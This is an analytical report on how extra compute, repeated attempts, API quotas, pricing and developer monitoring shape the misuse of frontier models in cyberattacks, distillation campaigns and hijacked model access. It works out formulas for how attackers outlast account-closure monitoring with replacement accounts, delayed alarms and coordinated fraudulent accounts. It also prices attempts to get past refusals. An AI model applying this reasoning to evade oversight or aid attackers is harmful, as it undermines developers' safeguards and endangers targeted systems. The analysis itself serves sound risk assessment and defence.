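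The strongest evidence for an advantage comes from further training. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on its own attempts while it searched for faster graphics code. The best program ran in 1,203 microseconds, compared with 2,061 for search without training and 1,371 for the best human entry. Training barely helped when the search did not reuse earlier programs, and the best time was then 5,274 microseconds. The training cost about $500 per problem on a commercial service that lets customers train open models. A customer could do this with a closed model only if its developer offered similar training.

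Beck and colleagues found the opposite with a different training method, which makes random changes to the weights and moves the model towards the changes that score best. On the circle-packing problem, it improved the average program but made the best one worse, and independent attempts with the unchanged model did better. The disagreement may come partly from what the training rewards. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained for average quality instead of favouring the best programs, their best time was 1,986 microseconds, hardly better than with no training. But Beck and colleagues also tried rewarding the best answers, which did not solve the problem.

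An attacker with only API access to a large model can get some of the benefit by training a small model to guide it. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to suggest changes, which a larger model turns into full solutions without further training. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), a small model learns to write the programs that direct another model's search. GPT-5.5, whose weights are private, matched or beat the best reported results on nine of 14 tasks when guided this way.

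Training during a search also needs attempts that differ in quality. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method works only on problems with graded scores, such as running time, where one failed attempt can be better than another. If a task is scored only as pass or fail and the model never passes, the attacker has no successful runs to train on.

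## How much more can a model do in cyberattacks when it is given more compute?

Cyberattacks are the best-measured case of extra compute helping with a harmful task, because testers can often check success exactly. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, and testers check whether it submits the right text. They can give the model longer runs or more attempts and record how its success rate changes.

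### Fifty million tokens per attempt

Testers usually limit the length of each attempt to keep costs down. To see how much difference these limits make, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a round in which the model acts and receives the result. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal, while older models gained less.

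Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and a success rate of 50% would take about 650 million.

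Individual runs were cheap. At AISI's limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier tasks to $20 on most hard ones, and came close to $100 on a few. Repeating runs many times is expensive, since a thousand runs at $10 each cost $10,000.

AISI cautions that it made enough attempts to show the trend but too few to measure success rates precisely. It also notes that results from METR, a research nonprofit, suggest the gains may stop at high budgets on some software engineering tasks. Later work supports the trend on cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

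### What a success costs

Whether an attacker can afford to keep trying depends on the cost of each run as well as the success rate. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also measuring the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. On one of Irregular's challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat tasks like these as practically solved.

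An attacker who spends the expected cost still has a sizeable chance of failing. On the second challenge, a 95% chance of success would take about 71 runs and $2,850. The cost estimate is also uncertain. One success in 24 runs would give the 4.16% success rate, and if that is its source, the true cost per success could plausibly be anywhere from about $200 to $38,000.

Cost per success depends on how long the attacker lets each run continue. Almost every run ends too early to succeed if the budget is very small, while a very large budget means the attacker keeps paying for runs after the model has made a mistake it can't recover from or met a problem it can't solve. The next table applies equal gains per doubling to AISI's illustration, assuming that every run uses its whole budget.

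| Tokens per run | Success rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million |
| 3 million | 8.1% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

If the success rate is a + b ln B for a budget of B tokens, the number of tokens per success is

B / (a + b ln B)

Cost per success is lowest where the success rate equals b, which is 7.8% in the example. AISI and Irregular also found that cost per success fell and then rose on their difficult tasks.

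The token budget per run that uses the least compute on average across a set of tasks can be too small for a particular task. Short runs keep the average down by solving the easier tasks. If an attacker's target takes at least 10 million tokens, runs of 3 million tokens will fail, however many the attacker makes.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured how success rises with spending on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. The open model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of them with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. Its cost per solved challenge rose from $1.03 to $1.45. The extra challenges it solved at the higher limit cost, on average, about four and a half times as much each as those solved at the lower limit.

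Extra spending helped much less with defence. Kassianik and colleagues also had models investigate a recorded intrusion by searching security logs, a task in which choosing the right searches mattered more than making many of them. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

The Cybench results also show that refusals can make a compute budget irrelevant. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% because it refused 106. These scores are almost no guide to what a thief could do with either model after removing its refusals.

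Cost per success matters most to attackers who have many possible targets and can fail without consequences. Irregular notes that for a state-backed group attacking one sensitive live system, the chance of success within the first few attempts may matter more than the cost.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, measured how token budgets affect the length of task a model can handle. The 80% time horizon is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most capable models, the paper estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens this horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

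The likely reason is that longer tasks need more work from a model as well as from a person. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens in these runs grew roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take, though with a lot of variation. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the run ended too soon.

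Newer models gained more from the larger budget. AISI estimated that, among models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Someone who steals a newer model therefore gets more out of each hour of spare hardware. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the cyber tasks and did so more consistently.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, lists only six tasks of 8 hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Without the usual 2.5-million-token cap, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation beyond the longest task it tested.

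On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Longer runs didn't help after that, but separate attempts at the same questions did raise coverage. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

### Claude Mythos Preview

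Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 50 million tokens per run, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete these tasks before April 2025.

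AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network in which a model must complete a chain of 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, and was still making progress when the tokens ran out.

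Repeated attempts would help a lot at that success rate. If the true chance of success is 30% per attempt, nine attempts give a 96% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% would fit the result.

A later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the earlier version had failed to finish. On AISI's six longest capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and AISI found that it solved the sixth on every attempt once the cap was removed.

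Neither range had active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### A thousand runs for $20,000

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found there was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but they stress that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could know in advance which run would succeed.

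Success costs more when the searcher wants a particular flaw than when any flaw will do. The same thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average finding cost a few hundred dollars. Someone who wanted only the 27-year-old flaw, and didn't know where to look, would have paid nearly $10,000 on average if just one of the thousand runs could find it. In another search, several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

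Automatic checks made these searches practical. For the type of flaw that Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for, existing software can tell real flaws from false reports almost perfectly. They had earlier sent Firefox's developers 112 reports from Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them described real flaws. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more work, but human experts gave exactly the same rating as Mythos Preview in 89% of 198 reports.

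Even a low success rate can matter in a large search. Anthropic made one run at each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the results on a five-step scale of severity. Mythos Preview reached the highest grade on ten fully updated programs. That is about one run in 700, so a test of only 100 runs would probably have recorded no successes at that grade. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the third grade once and never went higher.

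Opus 4.6 also rarely turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks, succeeding twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Even the lower rate could be useful to a thief. If Opus 4.6 made 300 attempts, its success rate was 1 in 150, and about 450 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. This assumes the flaws are equally hard to exploit, and an attacker who needs one particular flaw may do much worse.

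These figures exclude much of the difficulty of a real attack. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that every Firefox attempt began with a crash that someone had already found, and that Anthropic had removed some of the browser's protections. It adds that finding a flaw worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars, and the flaw may not be severe.

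Epoch AI notes that sceptics consider the danger exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. That launch is weaker evidence about what would happen if such a model were stolen, because people could use GPT-5.5 only through OpenAI's service.

Defenders can make many runs too. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month of its programme to repair important software. Once a defender fixes a flaw, attackers cannot exploit it on an updated system, however many times they try. But fixing flaws may take longer than finding them. In a July 2026 survey of more than 80 American security leaders, reported by Help Net Security, 37% said the biggest barrier to improvement was finding more flaws than they could fix.

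### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than earlier ranges and, unlike them, no weakness that AISI planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, without human help. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs.

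| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

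Retries would add little to GPT-6.2 Astra's results. It succeeded twelve times in a row, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%, and even at that rate a second attempt would raise the chance of at least one success to 95%. The token budget for each run mattered much more. The median run used 73.1 million tokens, so AISI's earlier limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half the runs before they succeeded.

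The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol are harder to interpret. Twelve failures in a row, for instance, would be consistent with a success rate as high as 22%. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's comment that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the public versions but are more relevant to a stolen copy. The range had automatic protections, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords but effectively already had a foothold, so the results don't show whether they could have broken in from outside.

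Zorz adds that the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and that one set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network's software also lacked the latest security updates. But AISI thinks better agent software, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

AISI concluded that the test supports OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, when given only a general goal. Irregular had been more reserved a few months earlier in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI and Irregular used different tests, and the extra access in Zero Energy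 may explain part of the difference in their findings.

### When do more attempts matter?

As with other tasks, extra attempts help most when the model succeeds rarely, and help little or not at all when it almost always succeeds or cannot succeed. The next table treats the observed success rates as exact and the attempts as independent.

| Test | Success per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
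|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Near certain | Near certain |
| Later Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| First Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 30% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Irregular's costlier challenge | 4.16% | 35% | 99% |
| Irregular's cheaper challenge | 1.7% | 16% | 82% |

A quota of 10 attempts would barely limit the attacker in the first three rows. In the last two, going from 10 attempts to 100 adds more than 60 percentage points to the chance of success. If about 1 in 10,000 attempts succeeds, the attacker would need tens of thousands of attempts, which would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at $10 each.

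A mid-range average success rate can still mislead, because it doesn't show whether retries would help. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on network attack and vulnerability tasks but only 52% on evasion tasks, which test whether a model can avoid detection. The model may always succeed on about half the evasion tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case retries wouldn't help. In a real attack, a failure to avoid detection may also prevent the attacker from trying again.

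As models improve, a task can quickly go from never being solved to being solved every time, leaving only a short period when retries matter. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which Irregular was already assessing in September, solved it in every completed run. This change would be slower for a thief, because a stolen copy does not receive the developer's later improvements. Retries remain useful on the same hard tasks until the thief improves the copy, gets a better model, or finds that defenders have fixed the flaws.

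## What do quotas, prices and monitoring prevent?

At current limits, an attacker with one ordinary account at a leading developer can make 10,000 short attempts in under an hour for about $240 to $300. Quotas and prices restrict long agent runs more, since each run can cost over $100. For short attempts, the main obstacle is that the developer may notice and close the account.

### What one account can buy

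Developers sort customers into tiers and raise their usage caps as their record and spending grow. Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Start, caps Claude Fable 5.2 at 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. The highest, Scale, raises the caps to 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives one cap for all tokens, which rises from 1 million a minute on the Build tier to 40 million on the Grow tier.

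Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 and $50. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra costs the same as Fable 5.2, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

If a short request is 500 tokens in and 500 out, or about 375 words each way, ten thousand of them cost $240 on Fable 5.2 and $300 on GPT-6 Astra. A model that reasons at length before replying would use more output tokens, so the requests would cost more and take longer.

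Long agent runs are harder to price. An agent usually resends its record to the model at every step, so most of its input is text that the developer's servers have already processed. Developers charge much less for this repeated text. On Fable 5.2 it costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price, and Anthropic doesn't count it toward the rate limit.

If repeated input makes up 90% of a 100-million-token run, new input 8% and output 2%, one run on Fable 5.2 costs about $178, including the surcharge for storing new input for reuse. One hundred such runs would cost about $17,800 on Fable 5.2, $19,600 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $29,000 on GPT-6 Astra. AISI's tests on the Zero Energy range suggest that these estimates are roughly right. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run there used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, 100 runs of 100 million tokens would cost about $23,000.

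The next table gives the shortest times the rate limits allow. The OpenAI times may be too long because they count repeated input towards the cap.

| Model and tier | 10,000 short requests | 100 long agent runs | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Start | 50 minutes | 33 hours | $500 |
| Fable 5.2, Build | 17 minutes | 11 hours | $1,000 |
| Fable 5.2, Scale | 6 minutes | 4 hours | $200,000 |
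| GPT-6 Astra, Build | 10 minutes | 7 days | Set for each customer |
| GPT-6 Astra, Launch | 3 minutes | 42 hours | Set for each customer |
| GPT-6 Astra, Grow | Under 1 minute | 4 hours | Set for each customer |

Both developers also limit how fast a customer's traffic can grow. OpenAI advises customers who already send a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, growing from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. Anthropic exempts batch jobs from its limit on growth. In a batch job, a customer submits up to 100,000 requests together and waits for the results. Batch requests also cost half the usual price, so 10,000 short requests to Fable 5.2 would cost $120.

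### Where the limits bind

The monthly spending cap restricts a small customer far more than the per-minute cap does. A Start customer using Fable 5.2 at full speed would reach the $500 monthly cap in about an hour. A Build customer would reach the $1,000 cap in about 42 minutes, and a Scale customer would reach theirs in about two days.

For long agent runs at $178 each, a Start customer can pay for two a month and would need just over four years to complete 100, while a Scale customer can pay for more than 1,100 a month. The per-minute caps would hardly slow the Scale customer, because the runs take so long. At the pace of AISI's median GPT-6.2 Astra run, 100 million tokens take about 21 hours, and a customer on the Build or Scale tier could run all 100 at once without reaching the per-minute cap.

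An attacker with money can often get a larger quota. OpenAI automatically moves customers up a tier once they have bought enough credit, and Anthropic does so as they build a history of use. Customers can also ask Anthropic for a larger quota, and those on its Custom tier have no monthly cap. An attacker who wants a large quota therefore has to look like a growing business for a while, which takes time and gives the developer more traffic to inspect.

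Price becomes an obstacle when each attempt is long and success is rare. If 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a success costs an average of $240 with short requests to Fable 5.2 and $1.78 million with long agent runs. At the Scale tier's spending cap, it would take about nine months to spend $1.78 million. A thief would avoid the cap but would still pay for hardware.

Attempts to get past refusals have been cheap for years. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported a total cost of $9 for up to 100 attempts on GPT-4o at each of the 159 requests in their test set, or up to 15,900 attempts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4o, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If the price was the same in 2024, sending and receiving the same number of tokens with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $29 to $36. Newer models may refuse more reliably, but the price of repeated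 attempts would deter few attackers.

### Succeeding before the account closes

Monitoring can end the attempts altogether. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and, independently, leads the developer to close the account with probability d. The attacker goes on to another attempt only if neither happens, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). Adding the chances of a first success on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

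p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = p / (p + d − pd)

The formula counts an attempt that both succeeds and exposes the attacker as a success, because closing the account cannot take back the answer.

With p = 0.001 and d = 0.002, the attacker has about a one in three chance of succeeding before losing access. As d falls towards zero, the chance rises towards 1. The next table adds a quota, which also stops the attacker after a fixed number of attempts.

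| Attempts allowed | Chance of success with monitoring | Chance of success without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 33% | Over 99% |
| No limit | 33% | 100% |

Under this monitoring, removing a quota of 1,000 attempts raises an attacker's chance of success by less than 2 percentage points. Removing the monitoring but keeping the quota raises it by 31 points. Removing both, as happens when a thief runs the model, raises it from 32% to near certainty.

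When p and d are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio. With d still at 0.002, an attacker whose attempts succeed 1 time in 10 has a 98% chance of succeeding before being caught, while one whose attempts succeed 1 time in 10,000 has a 5% chance. Monitoring therefore protects best on tasks that need the most attempts, where a thief also gains most from having no limits.

Stealing the weights removes the developer's monitoring, but the target of an attack on a live system can still detect it. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of alerting the developer and a separate 0.2% chance of alerting the target, either of which ends the attack. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, an API customer succeeds before being caught 20% of the time and a thief 33%. The thief can get close to certain success only by working offline, for instance on a private copy of the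 target's software.

### Late alarms and replacement accounts

The formula assumes that the developer closes the account at once. If the account stays open for another L attempts after the alarm, the chance of failure falls to

[1 − p / (p + d − pd)] × (1 − p)^L

In the same example, a delay of 1,000 attempts raises the attacker's chance from 33% to 75%, and a delay of 3,000 raises it to 97%. A customer on Anthropic's Start tier could make 1,000 short attempts in five minutes. A developer that reviews alarms once a day would therefore stop very few attackers of this kind, although it would still catch them afterwards.

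Rate limits help here by giving monitoring time to work. At 200 attempts a minute, an hour's delay allows 12,000 attempts, and the attacker almost always succeeds. At 10 a minute, it allows 600, and the attacker's chance of success is 63%. Limits this low would inconvenience many ordinary businesses, but a developer could apply them only to accounts that have already triggered an alarm.

Attackers can also open new accounts. If each account has an independent one in three chance of success, five accounts give an 87% chance of at least one success and ten give 98%. At p = 0.0001, one account gives only a 5% chance, so reaching 95% takes about 62 accounts. If replacing an account costs $50 in money and effort, monitoring at d = 0.002 adds an average of 10 cents to the cost of each attempt. That is four times the price of a short request to Fable 5.2, but negligible compared with the price of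 a $178 agent run.

The developer gains more if closing one account exposes the others. Let r be the chance that an alarm on one account leads the developer to the whole network and shuts it down. Assuming that the attacker can otherwise keep replacing accounts, each attempt ends the whole campaign with probability d × r, and the chance of success is

p / (p + dr − pdr)

With the same p and d, this is 83% if one alarm in ten exposes the network, 50% if half do, and 33% if all do. Linking accounts can therefore matter as much as detecting misuse on each account.

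An average detection rate can mislead in the same way as an average success rate. Suppose half of attackers use a model in ways that its monitoring never detects, while the other half face d = 0.004. The average is still 0.002, but all of the first half eventually succeed and a fifth of the second half do, so the overall chance of success is 60% instead of 33%. A developer that tests its monitoring only against known types of misuse would miss the undetected ones.

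### What developers look for

OpenAI describes automated checks designed to block harmful responses from GPT-6 Astra. Such checks can also interrupt a hosted agent, because it needs a new reply from the developer's servers at each step. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a block, a 1,000-step run gets through without one only 37% of the time.

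Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed on its own. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. When tens of thousands of variations of that prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, they reveal an attempt to copy a particular ability. Anthropic uses classifiers and what it calls behavioural fingerprinting to find such patterns, and has built separate tools to detect coordination between accounts. It also shares technical signs of misuse with other developers, cloud companies and authorities.

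False alarms limit how readily a developer can close accounts. Suppose 1 customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and a monitor flags 95% of attackers and 1% of everyone else. Only about 1% of the flagged customers would be attackers. An attacker who has to find one good answer with an imperfect verifier faces the same problem.

Repeated alarms make it easier for the developer to decide whether to close an account. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked 95.6% of single attempts, so someone who makes 100 attempts against it will trigger about 96 blocks. An ordinary customer with a 1% false-alarm rate will trigger about one block in 100 requests. If false alarms were independent, a rule that closes an account after 20 blocks would separate the two almost perfectly. The rule would also end most of those long sequences of attempts well before the hundredth.

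False alarms probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles an attack, such as security researchers. Developers deal with some of these customers by checking who they are. OpenAI sells a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, but only through a trusted-access programme called Daybreak. Customers need OpenAI's approval to join, and one part of the programme, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval.

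Anthropic lists Claude Mythos 5.1 as having limited availability but charges the same price for it as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. Price therefore does little to keep attackers away from the model. The restriction depends on who can get an account, which a thief with the weights would not need.

Privacy promises can make monitoring harder. OpenAI lets approved API customers use some services with zero data retention, meaning it does not keep their requests and replies. Automated checks can presumably still run as each request arrives, but investigators have less to examine if they later discover a pattern, so the approval process matters more for these customers than for others.

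### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Distillation campaigns, which train a model on a stronger model's outputs, are the best-documented case of people evading limits on a large scale. Distillation is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to do it with Claude without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

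Quotas do not seem to explain why the companies needed so many accounts. At today's limits, and ignoring the monthly spending cap, a single Scale account could send 16 million short requests to Fable 5.2 in about a week for $384,000. This comparison is rough because real exchanges about programming are often much longer and the campaigns used earlier models. However, Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek spread its traffic partly to increase throughput.

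The other reasons were to get access and to keep it when accounts were closed. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests from other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

These figures give a rough idea of how small d can be. The campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Even if Anthropic had closed every account, the chance of closure per exchange would have been about 0.15%. An attacker with p = 0.001 would then have had a 40% chance of success on each account. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. That puts the chance of closure per exchange at 0.03% or less and the same attacker's chance of success at 77% or more. Openly harmful requests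 are probably easier to notice than questions about programming, so monitoring may work better against them than these rates suggest.

Closing accounts is also less effective against distillation than against a search for one rare success, because almost every reply is useful as training data and the company doing the distilling keeps the replies it has already collected. Early detection still limits how many it collects. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

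Other developers had similar problems. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a White House memo described tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since at least late 2024, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic had publicly accused three of the six in February, more than a year after the earliest activity the agencies describe, though developers may have detected parts of it much sooner.

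Billions of tokens is also modest usage for a large customer. The 100 long agent runs priced above use 10 billion. A developer therefore cannot find such a campaign from its volume alone, and Anthropic also relied on evidence such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and technical data that matched particular companies.

### Espionage and stolen access

In one espionage campaign, attackers broke into some of their targets before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). According to The Hacker News (2025), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic closed the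 accounts and added ways to flag similar attacks.

Even two successes among 30 targets would mean a success rate of about 7% per target. At that rate, if each attempt carried a 2% risk of account closure, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding before the account closed. Such monitoring would usually not prevent the first success, but it would end the campaign after about 50 attempts on average. Anthropic's intervention may therefore have mattered most to organisations that the group had not yet reached. If the group had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic could not have seen the activity or cut off access.

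Some criminals avoid paying for a model or opening an account by using someone else's. This practice, called LLMjacking, relies on stolen credentials for a commercial service or on a privately run model that its owner has left open to the internet. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model, and it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of these requests were probes for usable models or credentials. The total therefore mostly reflects searches for free access rather than attacks.

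One set of instructions sent to the decoy directed an AI agent to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. The operators would have paid nothing for the model's work, and any ban would have applied to the account's owner.

The intruder's freedom depends on what they have taken over. On a commercial account, the owner's quota still applies and the developer can still inspect the traffic. On a privately run model, there may be no monitoring, so until the owner notices, the intruder is in much the same position as someone with stolen weights. The number of attempts is then limited by the owner's hardware.

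Account owners can reduce the damage by setting their own limits. Anthropic lets customers set lower rate and spending caps for each workspace, a separate division of the customer's account. OpenAI offers alerts when use stays close to a rate limit. A company that normally spends $200 a month gains little from a $200,000 allowance, and a lower cap would stop a thief much sooner.

### Misuse that nobody detects

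All of these cases became public because someone detected them, so they cannot show what share of misuse that monitoring catches. Large campaigns are probably overrepresented, since developers look for volume and repetition, among other signs. Someone who makes 50 attempts, gets a useful answer and leaves may never appear in a report.

The formula suggests a related bias, in which the known cases can make attackers look less capable than they are. With d = 0.002, attackers whose attempts succeed 1 time in 10 almost always succeed before triggering an alarm, while 95% of those who succeed 1 time in 10,000 trigger one first. If both groups stop after their first success, the known cases will consist mostly of attackers whose attempts rarely succeed.

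A rise in reported cases is hard to interpret for the same reason. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and related research, attaches one group label to Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign and 37 to a later misuse report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The later report may have more labels because it covers more ground, because misuse increased, or because detection improved.

Developers could estimate what they miss by comparing independent ways of finding misuse. If classifiers identify 40 misused accounts, tips from other companies identify 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

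40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the two methods found 50 accounts, so they probably missed about ten. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous accounts, which seems likely. The developer could test detection more directly by running decoy accounts that imitate misuse at different speeds and volumes, without telling the people who investigate alarms. The share of decoys they find would give the developer its own measurement of d, and the number of attempts each decoy makes before they find it would measure the delay before closure.

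## What does "unlimited" cost, and what still limits the attacker?

Someone who runs a stolen model is limited by a hardware budget instead of the developer's quota. The hardware cost depends on how much memory the model needs and how many tokens the hardware can process per hour.

### Fitting the model into memory

AI chips work quickly only with weights held in their own fast memory, so an attacker needs enough chips to hold the whole model. The minimum memory is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8-bit precision (one byte each).

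Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so five chips would be just enough to hold DeepSeek-V3. Running the model also takes memory for the text it is processing, and GMI Cloud's *Where to Deploy DeepSeek-V3 for Production AI Inference* (2026) gives eight H200s as the minimum for serving it commercially. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for a server with eight.

Larger models can need more than one server. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 8 bits per weight, it would need at least three of these servers. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would reduce that to two, usually with some loss of quality.

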